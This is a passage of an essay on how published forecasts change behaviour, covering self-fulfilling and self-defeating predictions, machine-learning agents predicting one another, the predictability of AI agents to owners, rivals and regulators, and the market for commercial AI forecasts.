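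A forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reactions to a published forecast. Suppose a candidate would win 56 per cent of the vote without a published forecast. If a trusted forecaster predicts a comfortable win, some of her supporters will stay at home. She loses half a point for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50. Publishing a forecast of 56 would therefore lower her vote to 53, but a forecast of 54 would lower it by 2 points, to 54, and so come true. Simon, and Grunberg and Modigliani, had this sort of adjustment in mind.

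Adjusting the forecast helps less when people gain by proving it wrong. Suppose a smuggler can take either of two equally good roads, and the police can watch only one. A website that both trust publishes a forecast that he will take the north road with 70 per cent probability. The police watch the north road, so he takes the south road. Any forecast other than 50 per cent gives the police a reason to choose one road and the smuggler a reason to choose the other. Only a forecast of 50 per cent, the equilibrium probability, can stay accurate once published, and it does not help the police decide which road to watch.

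Forecasts can also come true because people believe them. *Cross-Validation Equilibrium* (Spiegler and Waizmann, 2026) studies players who use machine learning to predict one another, with programs that learn from behaviour their own predictions have influenced. In one example, two players decide whether to join a project. When conditions are good, joining pays only if the other player is at least 75 per cent likely to join too. Both joining is then a Nash equilibrium and the best outcome for both. But if the programs learn from very noisy data, some forecasts are too low, and the players who receive them stay out. The programs then learn from data in which players join less often, and their forecasts fall further. In one equilibrium, each player joins only a quarter of the time, even when conditions are good.

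The same paper finds that noisier data make prices and output more volatile when two firms use such forecasts to decide how much to produce. Better data would reduce this volatility, but more accurate forecasts wouldn't help the police with the smuggler, because he can read them too.

### Predictable to whom

Whether an outcome is predictable depends on what the observer knows. In round 10 of the matching-pennies example, the matcher has a 98.9 per cent chance of playing heads. A rival that knew its learning rule and its starting point could work this out, play tails and almost certainly win. An observer who knew only the matcher's average over 20 rounds would have thought tails slightly more likely than heads.

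An agent's owner may be unable to predict its next decision, even though she can read its instructions, keep its records and rerun it on old cases. In tests of nuclear advice by Jensen and colleagues, models often gave different answers to the same question. Even if she could predict her own agent perfectly, she would still have to guess how other people's agents would respond.

Her rivals may be able to buy the same model and practise against it, so she has a reason to make its choices partly random, as good poker programs do. Randomness needn't make the market as a whole less predictable. If 1,000 shops each flip a fair coin to decide whether to hold a sale this week, nobody can predict what a particular shop will do, but the number of sales will almost certainly be between 450 and 550. This holds only if the shops decide independently, because if they all follow the same supplier's software,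 they may all hold a sale or all hold none.

A regulator often cares more about the total across shops than about any one shop, and may have the legal power to demand code and records that rivals can't see. Calvano and colleagues suggest testing the programs in a simulation. But the regulator would have to repeat the test when firms updated their software, and would need data from all the main competitors, since one firm's program is only part of the process.

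The public usually sees only the results and the forecasts that somebody chooses to publish. Commercial AI forecasts cost less than human ones. Hindustan Times reports that an answer from a team of superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. But the most valuable forecasts may never become public. Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are the quickest buyers, and he expects AI systems to dominate the prediction markets where ordinary people bet. Mantic, another forecasting company, has worked for the British government and for a large American company that wants to anticipate regulation.

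Some of this private knowledge becomes public through prices. If a fund learns that a share is worth £106 and buys until the price rises from £100 to £105, everyone else can see the new price, though the fund has already bought most of its shares for less. A government's private forecast of what a rival state will do leaves no public trace until the government acts on it.
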